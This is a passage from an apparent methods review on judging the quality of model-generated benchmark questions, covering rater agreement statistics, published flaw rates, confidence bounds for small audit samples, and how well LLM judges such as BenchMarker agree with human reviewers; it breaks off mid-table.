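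They agreed on 97.3% of the questions. Their chance-corrected agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.32.

Alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement that luck would produce. An agreement of 97.3% means that the raters agreed on 142 questions and disagreed on 4. Zheng and colleagues also report that at least one rater flagged 5 questions. It follows that both raters flagged just one question, and that each of the other four had a flag from only one of them.

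The 146 questions received 292 verdicts, of which 6 were "fatal flaw" and 286 were not. Two verdicts drawn at random from that pool would differ with probability

$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 6 \times 286}{292 \times 291} \approx 0.040.$$

The raters differed on 4 of 146 questions, so $D_o$ is about 0.027 and alpha is 1 − 0.027/0.040, or 0.32. This matches the published value.

Almost all of the 97.3% agreement comes from questions that neither rater flagged. Only 2 of the 6 flags fell on the same question, so if one rater flagged a question, the chance that the other had flagged it too was one in three. When flaws are this rare, alpha is nearly equal to that chance.

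Alpha is also very unstable. If the raters had agreed on one more of the five flagged questions, it would have been 0.56. If they had disagreed about the one they both flagged, it would have been slightly below zero. Raw agreement would have stayed between 96% and 98% in both cases.

The same raters can get very different kappas on different sets of questions. Suppose two raters each catch 80% of the flawed questions and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones, and their mistakes are independent. If half the questions are flawed, they agree on 79% of the questions and their kappa is 0.58. If 5% are flawed, they agree on 89% but their kappa is 0.33. If 2% are flawed, they agree on 90% but their kappa is 0.18. Kappa falls even though the raters are just as good at telling flawed questions from sound ones, because when flaws are rare, most of their flags are false alarms, which rarely coincide.

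So an alpha of 0.32 on the BenchBench questions could come from fairly good raters or bad ones. The rarity of flaws explains less of PubHealthBench's low kappa of 0.39, because with 16% of the questions flawed, the imaginary raters would reach 0.54. The real experts chose from five labels and could disagree about the type of flaw as well as whether there was one, which may explain part of the difference. But they also disagreed about what a question is allowed to leave unsaid, and more practice at spotting errors wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

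Low agreement makes the flaw rate depend heavily on how a developer combines the raters' verdicts. Zheng and colleagues count a question as fatally flawed if either rater flags it, which gives a rate of 3.4% for the BenchBench sample. The rate falls to 0.7% if both raters have to flag the question. The first rule is safer for deciding which questions to remove, since losing a few sound ones does little harm. Neither rule is clearly right for estimating how many questions are flawed, and it would be better to have the raters discuss the disputed questions, as the PubHealthBench experts did.

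The sample was also too small to show which models write worse questions. Two of the six models each had 2 of 25 questions flagged, one had 1, and three had none. Zheng and colleagues compared these rates with the share of each model's questions that their automatic checks had removed. The correlation was 0.46, but the 95% interval, from −0.57 to 1.00, is too wide to tell whether the human ratings agree with the automatic checks.

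### Should raters use a scale or a checklist?

The BenchBench raters also scored each question from 1 to 5 for ambiguity, correctness of the key, solvability and format. They agreed far less on these scores than on the yes-or-no verdict. Alpha was 0.02 for correctness of the key, −0.22 for format, −0.43 for solvability and −0.88 for ambiguity.

A value near −1 means the raters differed almost as consistently as they could, which can happen even if they have the same opinion of the questions. If one rater gave every question a 4 and the other gave every question a 5, alpha would be about −0.99, although both thought all the questions were good. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low values to this kind of difference in how the raters used the scale, and to most scores being near the top. For the ambiguity score, another possible explanation is that one rater took 5 to mean "very ambiguous"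 and the other took it to mean "not ambiguous at all". Either way, the scores are useless for finding ambiguous questions, and the researchers rely on the yes-or-no verdict for their quantitative results.

A yes-or-no verdict is easier to apply but doesn't record what is wrong with the question. A developer who wants to repair it needs to know whether it lacks a fact or has a wrong answer key.

A checklist needs only simple answers and records the type of flaw. Geisler and Kortemeyer (2026), in *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work*, used one for 543 physics problems that a chatbot had generated for 34 students preparing for an exam. Kortemeyer, who has taught introductory physics for over two decades, spent several days reading and solving all the problems and making about 10,000 judgments. The checklist has separate entries for whether the problem is clear, includes all essential information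 and has a unique solution, and for whether the chatbot's answer is correct. The entry on essential information explicitly covers missing assumptions, variables, units and boundary conditions.

These entries overlapped, but they were far from identical. Correlations among them ranged from 0.26 to 0.59. Problems with complete information were more likely to have a correct answer from the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.39, so some complete problems had wrong answers and some incomplete ones presumably had answers that Kortemeyer accepted. A single verdict would have merged these cases. (BenchMarker, the toolkit by Balepur and colleagues, has a longer checklist of 19 rules, which a language model applies.)

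The study had only one rater, so it can't show how far experts agree on such a list. A single expert can also overlook missing assumptions, because an experienced physicist fills in the usual conventions without noticing. If these match the conventions the model used when it wrote the problem, the problem looks complete to the physicist.

### What should the reviewer see first?

Reviewers can overlook a missing assumption when they see the answer key before working out their own answer. A reviewer who sees the covariance question with the key 1.25 will probably divide by 4, get 1.25 and pass the question. A reviewer who has to answer first may well divide by 3 and get 1.67, and the mismatch with the key then makes it hard to overlook that the question doesn't specify the divisor.

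Reading the source passage has the same effect. A reviewer who has just read the hospital report will assume the relapse question is about the patients in that study.

One of the published PubHealthBench questions shows how easily this happens. It asks how long heightened surveillance should last after everyone affected by a scabies outbreak in a care home has completed treatment. Harris and colleagues use it as an example of a mistake by OpenAI's o1, which answered four weeks. The guidance gives 12 weeks, but it counts them from the day the last known patient developed symptoms, which is earlier than the end of treatment. Someone who has the passage open will look for a number, find "12 weeks" and approve the question. Someone without it is more likely to ask when the 12 weeks begin. (Four weeks is probably too short in either case, so o1 may well deserve to lose the point.)

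The PubHealthBench reviewers needed to see the guidance and the key to judge whether each question matched the guidance and whether the key was the best option. This is a good way to find wrong keys and distractors that are too good, but not missing context. The reviewers mostly found distractors that were too good. Few of the invalid questions lacked context, which could mean that the prompt worked, that the reviewers classed such questions as acceptable, or that they didn't notice the problem.

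KLEAR's two-stage review addresses part of this problem. Kim and colleagues start with an existing exam question and write down the rules and facts behind it, which they call the anchor bundle. GPT-5.5 then writes a harder question that is supposed to require only that knowledge. In the first stage, annotators see the question, the options and the key, but not the bundle. They judge whether the question reads naturally, whether the situation is realistic, and whether the form of the options gives the answer away. In the second stage, after recording these judgments, they see the bundle and judge whether it supports the key and whether the question requires the intended kind of reasoning.

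This order stops the bundle from influencing the first set of judgments, but it isn't designed to reveal a missing assumption. The annotators see the key from the start and are instructed not to check the answer until the second stage, when they also have the bundle. If the bundle for the covariance question contained only the population formula, 1.25 would follow and the question would pass.

KLEAR has a criterion called stem determinacy, which requires that the stem have one reading and supply everything needed to answer. Only the language model that audits the questions applies this criterion. The model judged that about 1% of the 1,964 first drafts failed it. GPT-5.5 then revised the rejected drafts. By the auditing model's count, the revisions fixed all of these failures but introduced 37 new ones in other questions.

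The human review was still worthwhile, because annotators found at least one defect in 49 of 301 questions (16%) that had passed all eleven of the model's criteria. The most common defect was a question that didn't read clearly, which can include ambiguous wording. Kim and colleagues used professional data annotators and did not require them to have expert knowledge of each subject. That would be a serious limitation for judging what specialists take for granted.

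Missing assumptions would be easier to find if experts answered the question before seeing the key, the passage or the options, and wrote down anything they had to assume. NBME recommends covering the options, which can otherwise hide a gap in the stem. Each answer would then amount to a sample from $B(q)$, the assumptions that competent readers actually adopt.

One expert is often not enough to expose an ambiguous question. If a share $r$ of experts would choose the reading that the answer key is based on, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent solvers chooses another is $1 - r^n$. When 70% of experts share the key's reading, one solver exposes the problem 30% of the time, two solvers 51% and five solvers 83%. If 95% share it, even five solvers expose it less than a quarter of the time, although such a flaw also does less harm. These figures assume that each expert thinks of only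 one reading. Some will think of more, and asking experts to state their assumptions should encourage this.

PubHealthBench came close to such a test. Five employees who were not public-health specialists and had not reviewed the questions split 600 of them and answered without seeing the key. They scored 88%, so about 72 answers differed from the key. Harris and colleagues use the score to compare people with models, but those 72 questions would also be a good place to look for flaws the reviewers missed. The test was not ideal for finding flaws, because participants saw the options and could use a search engine, which might have led them straight to the source passage.

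The main objection to this kind of review is the time it takes. PubHealthBench participants were advised to spend at most two minutes per question. At that speed, one person would need about 270 hours to answer all 8,090 questions, and an expert needs much longer than two minutes to work through a hard problem properly. A developer can save time by having experts solve only a random sample, which is enough to estimate how common the flaw is but leaves the rest of the benchmark unchecked.

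An answer that differs from the key also needs checking, because the solver may have made a mistake. Another expert can compare the two answers and the assumptions behind them, and decide whether both are defensible. People seem to be fairly good at this once they see both answers, as the experts were in the study of Polish medical exams.

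## How common are these flaws, and how sure can one be of the rate?

Published flaw rates for generated questions range from zero to over 70%. Most of this spread comes from what the reviewers counted and when, so the figures are a poor guide to which method writes better questions.

Two studies report the lowest flaw rates. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, generated 1,854 multiple-choice problems from textbooks. Experts found wrong answer keys in 3% of a machine-learning sample and in none of the finance samples. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, had a model turn competition mathematics problems into templates that produce new variants, and auditors found no errors in 209 of these variants. At the other extreme, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Generation Pipelines for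 LLM Agents*, kept 187 of the 678 candidate tasks they inspected for SkillGenBench, which tests whether models can extract reusable procedures from code and documents.

Other studies fall in between. Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025), in *YourBench*, present a tool that turns any collection of documents into a benchmark, and report that about 85% of its questions are valid. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, report 89.1% for generated programming tasks. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo recreate two reading-comprehension datasets that people had written, CondaQA (about negation) and DROP (about quantities). Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *KNIGHT*, compared several ways of generating questions with the same model. (The rates for PubHealthBench and BenchBench, 5.5% and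 3.4%, are near the low end.)

| Source | Who reviewed | Items | What counted as a flaw | Stage | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues, machine learning | One PhD graduate | 100 | Wrong key | After filtering | 3% |
| Islam and colleagues, finance | One PhD student | 102 | Wrong key | After filtering | 0% |
| Cheng and colleagues, fresh variants | Six auditors with PhDs | 209 | Wrong answer, unclear wording or a changed computation | After automatic checks | 0% |
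| Cheng and colleagues, harder versions | The same auditors | 2,299 | Wrong answer or unclear wording | After automatic checks, before repair | 24.6% |
| Shashidhar and colleagues | Twenty trained annotators, three per question | About 2,000 | Unclear, illogical, or not answerable from the source | After filtering | About 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | Three expert annotators | 300 | Wrong tests, or tests that don't match the task | After filtering | 10.9% |
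| Gill and colleagues, CondaQA | One author | 114 | Breaks the dataset's guidelines | After filtering | 27.2% |
| Gill and colleagues, DROP | One author | About 100 | Breaks the dataset's guidelines | After filtering | 11.3% |
| Amanlou and colleagues, model alone | Domain experts | 600 | Not exactly one correct option | No filtering | 13.2% |
| Amanlou and colleagues, full method | Domain experts | 600 | Not exactly one correct option | After filtering | 2.0% |
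| Zhou and colleagues | The benchmark's makers | 678 | Fails any of five criteria, including difficulty | After automatic checks, before release | 72.4% |

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The 72% for SkillGenBench is a rejection rate, and many of the rejected tasks may have been perfectly clear. A candidate had to have moderate difficulty, a clear specification, a result that a program can grade, tests that cover the task, and tests of good quality. A sound task that was too easy failed. Automatic checks had also already sent back tasks that a strong model could solve too often, with or without the source material. As the arithmetic of difficulty filters showed earlier, this kind of selection can raise the share of flawed tasks among those that remain. (A later check, which required a model to solve the task with a reference procedure, should have removed some of them again.)

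The flaw rate within a single study can depend heavily on when it is measured. For the harder versions in *VeRA*, the model changed the structure of a problem as well as its numbers, and a program computed the new answer. Auditors accepted 1,733 of 2,299 at first, so about 25% failed. After repairs, 2,187 were usable and about 5% were not. The released set contains only questions that the auditors accepted, so its flaw rate is zero by their judgment.

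Cheng and colleagues also had a model pick the hardest of up to five versions of each problem, and these picks failed the first audit more often. The failure rate rose from 10% to 21% for problems from one AIME competition, from 27% to 31% for a harder set called Beyond-AIME, and from 36% to 46% for a set of olympiad problems. The first comparison includes only 14 picks and the last only 50, so chance could explain some of the increase. Still, one would expect an increase if flawed questions tend to look hard.

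Studies differ in what they count as a flaw as much as in the stage at which they measure it. Islam and colleagues count a problem as an error only if its answer key is wrong. Gill and colleagues count any departure from the instructions given to the original human writers. For example, a CondaQA question has to be about an implication of a negated statement, so a clear question with a single correct answer is invalid if it asks about a different sentence.

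The judgments also depend on who makes them. Gill and colleagues asked 16 researchers and doctoral students in language processing to judge 63 generated questions that one of the authors had also judged. For CondaQA, the author accepted 24 of 31 questions and the researchers accepted 20, but the published percentages imply that both accepted only 15 of the same questions and both rejected 2. They therefore agreed on 17 of the 31, or 55%, which is slightly less than the agreement expected by chance, about 58%. They agreed more often on DROP, on 27 of 32 questions. The 27% flaw rate for CondaQA comes from that one author's judgments, and another reviewer could easily have found a different rate.

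Three people rated each YourBench question, which is better, but their published agreement can't be compared directly with the kappa of 0.39 for the PubHealthBench experts. Shashidhar and colleagues report a value of 0.71 for Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance. AC1 assumes much less chance agreement than kappa does when one verdict dominates. Suppose 80% of the individual ratings were "valid". AC1 would then put chance agreement at 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, so a value of 0.71 would mean that two annotators agreed about 80% of the time. Kappa would put chance agreement at 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, so the same ratings would give a kappa of about 0.38. On that assumption, the YourBench annotators agreed about as well as the PubHealthBench experts.

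### How many of the flaws are missing assumptions?

None of these seven studies counts missing assumptions separately, and some could hardly have detected them. The YourBench annotators read each question next to its source and judged whether the source answered it. The relapse question from the hospital report would easily pass this test. The test is adequate when models also receive the document. When they don't, the 15% leaves out many questions with missing assumptions and includes other questions that are invalid for unrelated reasons.

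In SkillGenBench, an underspecified task could fail on either difficulty or specification, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how many failed on each. The CreativeBench annotators gave one yes-or-no verdict on whether the tests were correct and matched the description, so a "no" could mean that the description left out a requirement or that the test was wrong. Cheng and colleagues name three kinds of error in their harder versions: wording that allows two readings while the program computes a single answer, programs that mishandle boundary cases, and values that make the problem trivial. Only the first is ambiguity, and they report no separate counts for the three.

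The textbook problems are the best evidence that missing assumptions can be rare. Islam and colleagues had a model look for undefined notation and implicit assumptions in each draft and repair any it found. Experts then solved the problems independently before comparing their answers with the key, the order most likely to expose a missing assumption. They rated the wording as consistently clear. In all three wrong keys, a constant, normalisation or scaling factor was missing or misapplied when a theorem was used. These look like ordinary mistakes in the solution, although a disputed normalisation can also come from a convention the question didn't state, as with the divisor in the covariance question.

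However, only one expert reviewed the problems in each field, which is often too few to expose an unstated convention. This careful review was also slow, taking 118 hours for 290 problems, or about 24 minutes each. At that speed, checking all 1,854 would take about 740 hours, whereas generating them cost about $515 in model fees.

### Does giving the model a source help?

*KNIGHT* allows a fairer comparison because the same model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote all the questions and the auditors applied the same four labels. In the simplest condition, the model wrote questions from memory. In the others, it received Wikipedia passages, with or without a knowledge graph and a validator. The knowledge graph was a network of facts extracted from the passages, which the model used to write questions that connect several facts. The validator was a model that rejected questions with faults such as several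 correct answers.

Experts checked 100 questions from each condition for each of six sets, covering history, biology and mathematics at two levels of difficulty. These are the average numbers of flags per 100 questions:

| What the model had | Not exactly one correct option | Key not supported | Overlapping options | Repeated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.2 | 23.0 | 6.2 | 15.2 |
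| Passages | 5.0 | 10.2 | 4.3 | 14.0 |
| Passages and validator | 4.3 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Passages and graph | 6.0 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Passages, graph and validator | 2.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The first column is the closest to this flaw, although it also includes questions with two correct options for other reasons. The count fell from 79 to 30 out of 600 with passages, and to 12 with the full method.

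The validator's effect is less clear than Amanlou and colleagues suggest. They write that adding it to the passages sharply reduced questions without a single correct answer, but the count went from 30 to 26, which could easily be luck. What it sharply reduced was repetition, from 84 questions to 8. It seems to have helped much more when the model also had the graph, where the count for the first column fell from 36 to 12. (The full method also controlled difficulty, so the validator may not deserve all the credit.)

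The design of the audit may also have favoured the questions written with passages. The experts didn't know which condition they were judging, but they received the same evidence as the model, so they judged the first condition's questions without passages. Reviewers who have just read the source tend to overlook missing context, so some of the drop from 13.2 to 5.0 could come from the experts having read the passages. Auditing every question twice, first without the passages and then with them, would show how much.

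GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and current models probably write fewer flawed questions. The differences between the conditions are more informative than the rates themselves.

### A valid question can still be a poor test

A developer could lower the flaw rate by asking for simpler questions, which have fewer assumptions to leave out. But Gill and colleagues found that generated questions can follow the rules well and still be too easy.

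They compared models on the original and generated datasets, using only generated questions that one author had judged valid and for which at least two of three people gave the same answer. On DROP, all seven models scored 17 to 22 points higher on the generated version. On CondaQA, six of the seven scored 6 to 15 points higher, and Llama 3.3 scored the same. The models' ranking also changed. OpenAI's o3-mini was sixth of seven on the original CondaQA questions and first on the generated ones.

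Researchers looking at the questions would probably not have predicted this, since the 16 language researchers and students who compared them often preferred the generated questions to the human ones. Gill and colleagues think this preference arose because the generated text was simpler and stuck more closely to the definitions. They wonder whether their filters, which raised validity considerably, also made the questions easier.

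Shashidhar and colleagues used a few Wikipedia pages to recreate seven subjects from MMLU. Eight models scored lower on the new questions than on the originals but ranked in the same order. Flawed questions also lower scores, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean the new benchmark is better.

### People write flawed questions too

Islam and colleagues compare their results with the rates of flawed questions in two benchmarks whose questions people wrote or collected. The rate was 6.5% for MMLU in an audit by Gema and colleagues, and 5% for GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, in an audit by Vendrow and colleagues (2025). The HLE-Verified audit also found defects in Humanity's Last Exam. A generated benchmark in which 5% of the questions are flawed is therefore not unusually bad.

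It is harder to show that generated questions are better. Islam and colleagues claim an error rate "significantly lower" than that of MMLU and GSM8K, but Gema and colleagues also counted ambiguous questions, while the textbook study counted only wrong answer keys. The machine-learning sample is also too small to support the claim. If the true rate were 5%, a random sample of 100 would contain three errors or fewer about 26% of the time. The finance result is stronger, because at that rate a random sample of 102 would contain no errors only about 0.5% of the time.

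In the study by Gill and colleagues, the same people judged human-written and generated questions by the same rules, which avoids the problem of different definitions. They accepted 58% of the human-written CondaQA questions and 65% of the generated ones, and for DROP, 78% and 81%. Each gap amounts to one or two questions, so the results show no real difference. Gill and colleagues considered the human-written questions valid despite these verdicts, which again shows how much the measured rate depends on the reviewer's strictness.

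Cheng and colleagues provide weaker evidence on GSM8K. They measured how often GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed a question, reasoning that two strong models rarely fail the same easy problem unless it is flawed. Both missed 2.1% of the original questions and 0.8% of the rewritten ones. The rewriting may have removed some flaws, but GPT-5 also wrote the templates for the new versions, so its own wording and answers may have been easier for it to match.

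### How precise is a rate from a sample?

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as a flaw, a reviewed sample would only give an estimate of the rate in the whole benchmark. Suppose reviewers find $x$ flawed questions among $n$ chosen at random, so that the observed rate is $\hat p = x/n$. The Wilson interval is a standard way to give a range for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

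For a 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly when flaws are rare. For 3 errors in 100 it gives a lower limit below zero, and for no errors it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the benchmark was certain to have no flaws. Wilson's formula avoids both problems by pulling the estimate slightly towards 50%, and this effect shrinks as the sample grows.

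For the 3 errors in 100 machine-learning problems, the interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5%, so the true rate could be well below MMLU's or somewhat above it. The same formula reproduces the published interval for PubHealthBench. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the width takes roughly four times as many questions.

The machine-learning and finance problems may not differ in quality. If both groups had the same true error rate, all three errors would still fall in the machine-learning sample about 12% of the time.

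Rates for individual models are even less certain. Shashidhar and colleagues report that 96% of o3-mini's questions and 91% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's were valid. They tested 26 models, so if they divided the 2,000 questions evenly, each percentage rests on about 77 questions. The intervals would then be about 89% to 99% for o3-mini and 82% to 96% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which overlap considerably.

It also helps to check the denominator of a reported percentage. The 89.1% for CreativeBench can't be a share of 300 tasks, because 267 would be 89.0% and 268 would be 89.3%. It could be an average over the three annotators, since 802 of 900 verdicts is 89.1%, or a weighted average of the benchmark's two parts. Treating it as a share of 300 tasks gives an interval of about 8% to 15% for the flaw rate. Treating it as a share of 900 verdicts would make the interval too narrow, because three verdicts on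 the same task provide less information than verdicts on three different tasks.

### What does it mean to find no flaws?

If the true flaw rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen questions are all sound is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, a clean sample would be too unlikely. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

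because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This "rule of three" is accurate enough for most purposes once $n$ is above 30 or so.

By the exact formula, finding no errors in 80 corporate-finance problems means the true error rate is probably below 3.7%. For the 22 personal-finance problems, the bound is 12.7%, so that sample provides very little information on its own.

Gill and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested each promising prompt on 16 questions. The final prompt for DROP produced 16 valid questions out of 16, which is compatible with a flaw rate of up to 17%. In the larger sample, 11% were invalid. They had also kept revising the prompt until it scored well, and the best score from several small samples tends to overstate a prompt's quality. A developer should therefore measure the final rate on questions that weren't used to choose the prompt, as Gill and colleagues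 did.

For the 209 fresh variants in *VeRA*, the bound is 1.4%. The auditors accepted 220 items, but 11 repeated the original problem because the model had failed to produce a working template. Cheng and colleagues rightly excluded those 11 from the calculation.

Even the 209 are not fully independent. They come from 149 families, each with its own template and answer program. Of these, 60 families contributed two variants and 89 contributed one. If a template leaves out a condition, both of its variants will probably have the same flaw, so auditors learn little from checking the second. Counting each family once raises the bound to 2.0%. The correct bound should lie between that and the one calculated from all 209, depending on how often variants of the same family share their flaws.

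This matters more when a benchmark has many questions from each source. With $m$ sampled questions per source and a correlation $\rho$ between flaws in the same source, $n$ questions are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose reviewers check 200 questions, ten from each of 20 textbook chapters, and the correlation is 0.2. The sample is worth about 71 independent questions, and the bound after finding no flaws rises from 1.5% to about 4.2%. Reviewers can avoid most of this loss by checking fewer questions from each of more chapters.

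All these bounds assume that reviewers notice every flaw. If they notice only a share $r$ of flaws, the rule becomes roughly $3/(rn)$. In the earlier example, where 70% of experts share the key's reading of an ambiguous question, a single solver exposes the problem only 30% of the time. At that detection rate, 209 clean variants would support a bound of about 4.7% instead of 1.4%. The *VeRA* auditors probably did better, because they also judged whether the wording was clear. Their task was also relatively easy, since each variant kept the structure of a published competition problem with a known answer. The bound doesn't apply to questions a model writes from scratch, or even to the harder versions in the same study, a quarter of which failed their first audit.

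## Can another language model detect a missing assumption?

The experts who checked the textbook problems took about 24 minutes per problem, so many developers have a language model, called an LLM judge, do the checking instead. Judges find many incomplete questions, especially when they can compare a question with a worked solution. They also flag many sound questions, and they can miss an assumption for the same reason the model that wrote the question did.

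### How to instruct a judge

Developers usually define the flaw in the prompt, show examples of it, and ask for a reason along with the verdict. They do this because the simplest prompt, "Is this question ambiguous?", doesn't specify how much a question may leave unsaid, and models are bad at judging this. In Su and Cardie's test, GPT-4o flagged most of the clear questions too.

BenchMarker, the toolkit by Balepur and colleagues, has a separate prompt for each of its 19 rules. The prompt gives the rule's name and definition, three questions that break the rule and three that follow it. The judge model outputs "pass" or "fail", a confidence rating from 1 to 10 and a brief explanation. Checking one question against all 19 rules costs 10 to 15 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2 or 3 cents with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

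The model's explanation is useful because a person can check it quickly. For example, a statistician can confirm in a few seconds that "the question doesn't specify whether the data are a sample or a population", and the developer can see what to add. If the model returned only "fail", the statistician would have to find the problem without help.

The rules come from a rubric that education researchers published in 2006 after studying nursing exams. Many concern the form of the options, which should be similar in length, in numerical order and without "all of the above". Others prohibit hints that help a student guess. Four come close to covering a missing assumption: the wording must be clear, the stem must ask one focused question, the stem must state the whole problem, and exactly one option must be best. But no rule directly covers a missing fact or convention. The covariance question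 could easily pass all 19 rules, because every word in it is clear and it asks for one thing. If 1.67 were among the options, a careful judge might notice two good answers.

The general instruction to answer "pass" in borderline cases also makes missing assumptions harder for the judge to catch. It keeps an audit from overcounting flaws, but many missing assumptions are borderline because people can disagree about how much a reader should be expected to supply.

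### How well do judges agree with people?

Balepur and colleagues tested their judges against 8,042 human judgments. Of these, 7,542 each apply one writing rule to one question, and the other 500 concern other problems, such as whether a question already appears online. The researchers made 3,419 of the writing-rule judgments for questions from research benchmarks and took the other 4,123 from an earlier study of university exams.

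They compared 23 language models with SAQUET, a specialised tool that combines hand-written checks with GPT-5 judges. SAQUET's developers had tuned it on the same student exams. These are some of the results, with a trivial judge that never finds a flaw for comparison:

| Judge | Accuracy, research benchmarks | Kappa | Accuracy, student exams | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 0.53 | 86% | 0.33 |
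| GPT-5 | 81% | 0.50 | 87% | 0.30 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 79% | 0.48 | 83% | 0.28 |
| Command R (open weights) | 77% | 0.38 | 89% | 0.31 |
| SAQUET | 78% | 0.28 | 93% | 0.48 |
| Always "no flaw" | 74% | 0.00 | 93% | 0.00 |

The general models have a much lower kappa on the exams than on the research benchmarks, with Gemini's falling from 0.53 to 0.33. Some of this drop is probably due to flaws being rarer on the exams, which lowers kappa even if a model judges equally well. People found a violation in 26% of the judgments on research benchmarks and in only about 7.5% of those on exams.

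The published accuracy and F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) allow a rough estimate of how many violations Gemini caught and how many false alarms it raised. In 1,000 judgments on research benchmarks, 260 were violations. Gemini caught about 175 of them and raised about 95 false alarms. In 1,000 judgments on exams, 75 were violations, and Gemini caught about 45 and raised about 110 false alarms. Its recall was therefore about 67% on the benchmarks and 60% on the exams, and it wrongly flagged 12% or 13% of the sound cases in both. If recall and the false-alarm rate had been the same on exams as on benchmarks, the lower share of violations alone would have reduced kappa to about 0.34.

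So Gemini was nearly as good a judge of exams as of benchmarks, but its flags were worth much less. About 65% of them were right on the benchmarks and only 29% on the exams. A developer whose questions are mostly sound should expect something closer to the second figure. (The filter for PubHealthBench, with a precision of about 26%, was in the same range.)

On the exams, about half of SAQUET's flags were correct, and it caught about half of the violations. This was the best result on exams in the comparison, but SAQUET's developers had tuned it on those exams, and it caught only about 28% of the violations in research benchmarks. Balepur and colleagues call their own toolkit the state of the art because, with GPT-5, it has a higher average over the two sets, but the lead is small (0.40 to 0.38).

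The averages also hide large differences between rules. The breakdown by rule covers only Command R, an open model from the company Cohere. Its kappa was 0.94 for finding "none of the above" among the options and 0.74 for checking whether numbers were in order, which a short computer program could do as well. For the rules closest to missing assumptions, the values were far lower:

| Rule | Kappa for Command R |
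|---|---|
| The stem states the whole problem | 0.37 |
| The wording is clear and unambiguous | 0.35 |
| The stem asks one focused question | 0.31 |
| Exactly one option is best | 0.26 |

For each rule, BenchMarker uses the model that agreed best with people. It uses GPT-5 for clear wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro for a focused stem, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a single best answer. These models presumably agree with people more than Command R does. But Balepur and colleagues picked them with the same data they used to measure agreement, and the best of 23 results is usually somewhat inflated by luck. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

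The researchers had GPT-5 check the benchmark questions first, then chose up to ten that it had flagged and ten that it had not, for each rule and benchmark, for human labeling. This ensures that rare flaws appear in the sample, but it can also make recall look better than it would on randomly chosen questions, where the flaws GPT-5 misses are scattered among the many questions it passes. The labelers were graduate students in computer science, two of whom agreed at least 85% of the time on each rule. They can see that a question like "What are social?" is unclear, but they are less likely to know that a chemistry question depends on a convention it doesn't mention. If neither the student nor the model notices the missing convention, the comparison counts this as agreement.

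### What BenchMarker found in existing benchmarks

Balepur and colleagues then ran the judges on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. The five most common flaws were ambiguous stems, unclear language, indirect questions, implausible distractors, and options that didn't fit the grammar of the stem. The share of questions that broke two or more rules was 25% for a set of SAT mathematics questions, 64% for MMLU, and 100% for HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the best continuation of a text.

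These shares don't measure the same thing as the flaw rates in the previous section. HellaSwag's format nearly guarantees a violation, because one rule forbids questions that ask the reader to complete a sentence. In the audit by Gema and colleagues, experts judged 6.5% of the MMLU questions to be flawed, about a tenth of BenchMarker's share. Most of the difference must come from faults that don't affect the correct answer or from false alarms.

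False alarms add up quickly when a judge applies 19 rules to each question. If it wrongly flags a sound question 5% of the time on each rule, independently, the chance of two or more false alarms is

$$1 - 0.95^{19} - 19 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{18} \approx 25\%.$$

That is as high as the whole share reported for the SAT questions, so a developer should look at which rules a question broke and not just count them. Some of the flags on the SAT questions may still be correct, because the errors of real judges are not independent and differ from rule to rule.

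The flags are somewhat related to how models perform. Ten models correctly answered 75% of the questions flagged for two or more writing errors and 83% of the others. Unclear wording probably explains part of this gap, but hard questions also tend to be long and technical, so they may be flagged more often even when nothing is wrong with them. When Balepur and colleagues removed the questions with two or more flagged errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first in the ranking and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random moved each of these two models by only one place.

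The toolkit can also compare two versions of a benchmark. BenchMarker found a distractor that was correct in 22% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, which has extra distractors written by a model, compared with 10% in MMLU. One flagged question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", and one distractor is "does not change".

It would be easy to conclude from this that model-written distractors are worse, but MMLU-Pro also has more of them. An MMLU question has three distractors, and most MMLU-Pro questions have nine. If each group of three contains a correct one 10% of the time, nine distractors would contain at least one 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the time. By this measure, the new distractors are no more likely to be correct than the old ones. The harm to the benchmark is the same either way, since one correct distractor is enough to make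 an item unfair. (The 22% is itself a model's verdict, made under a rule on which Command R agreed poorly with people.)

Finally, Balepur and colleagues gave three models questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, together with the errors that BenchMarker had found in them. The models had to fix these errors:

| Model | Two or more errors before | After | No errors after | Gained a new error |
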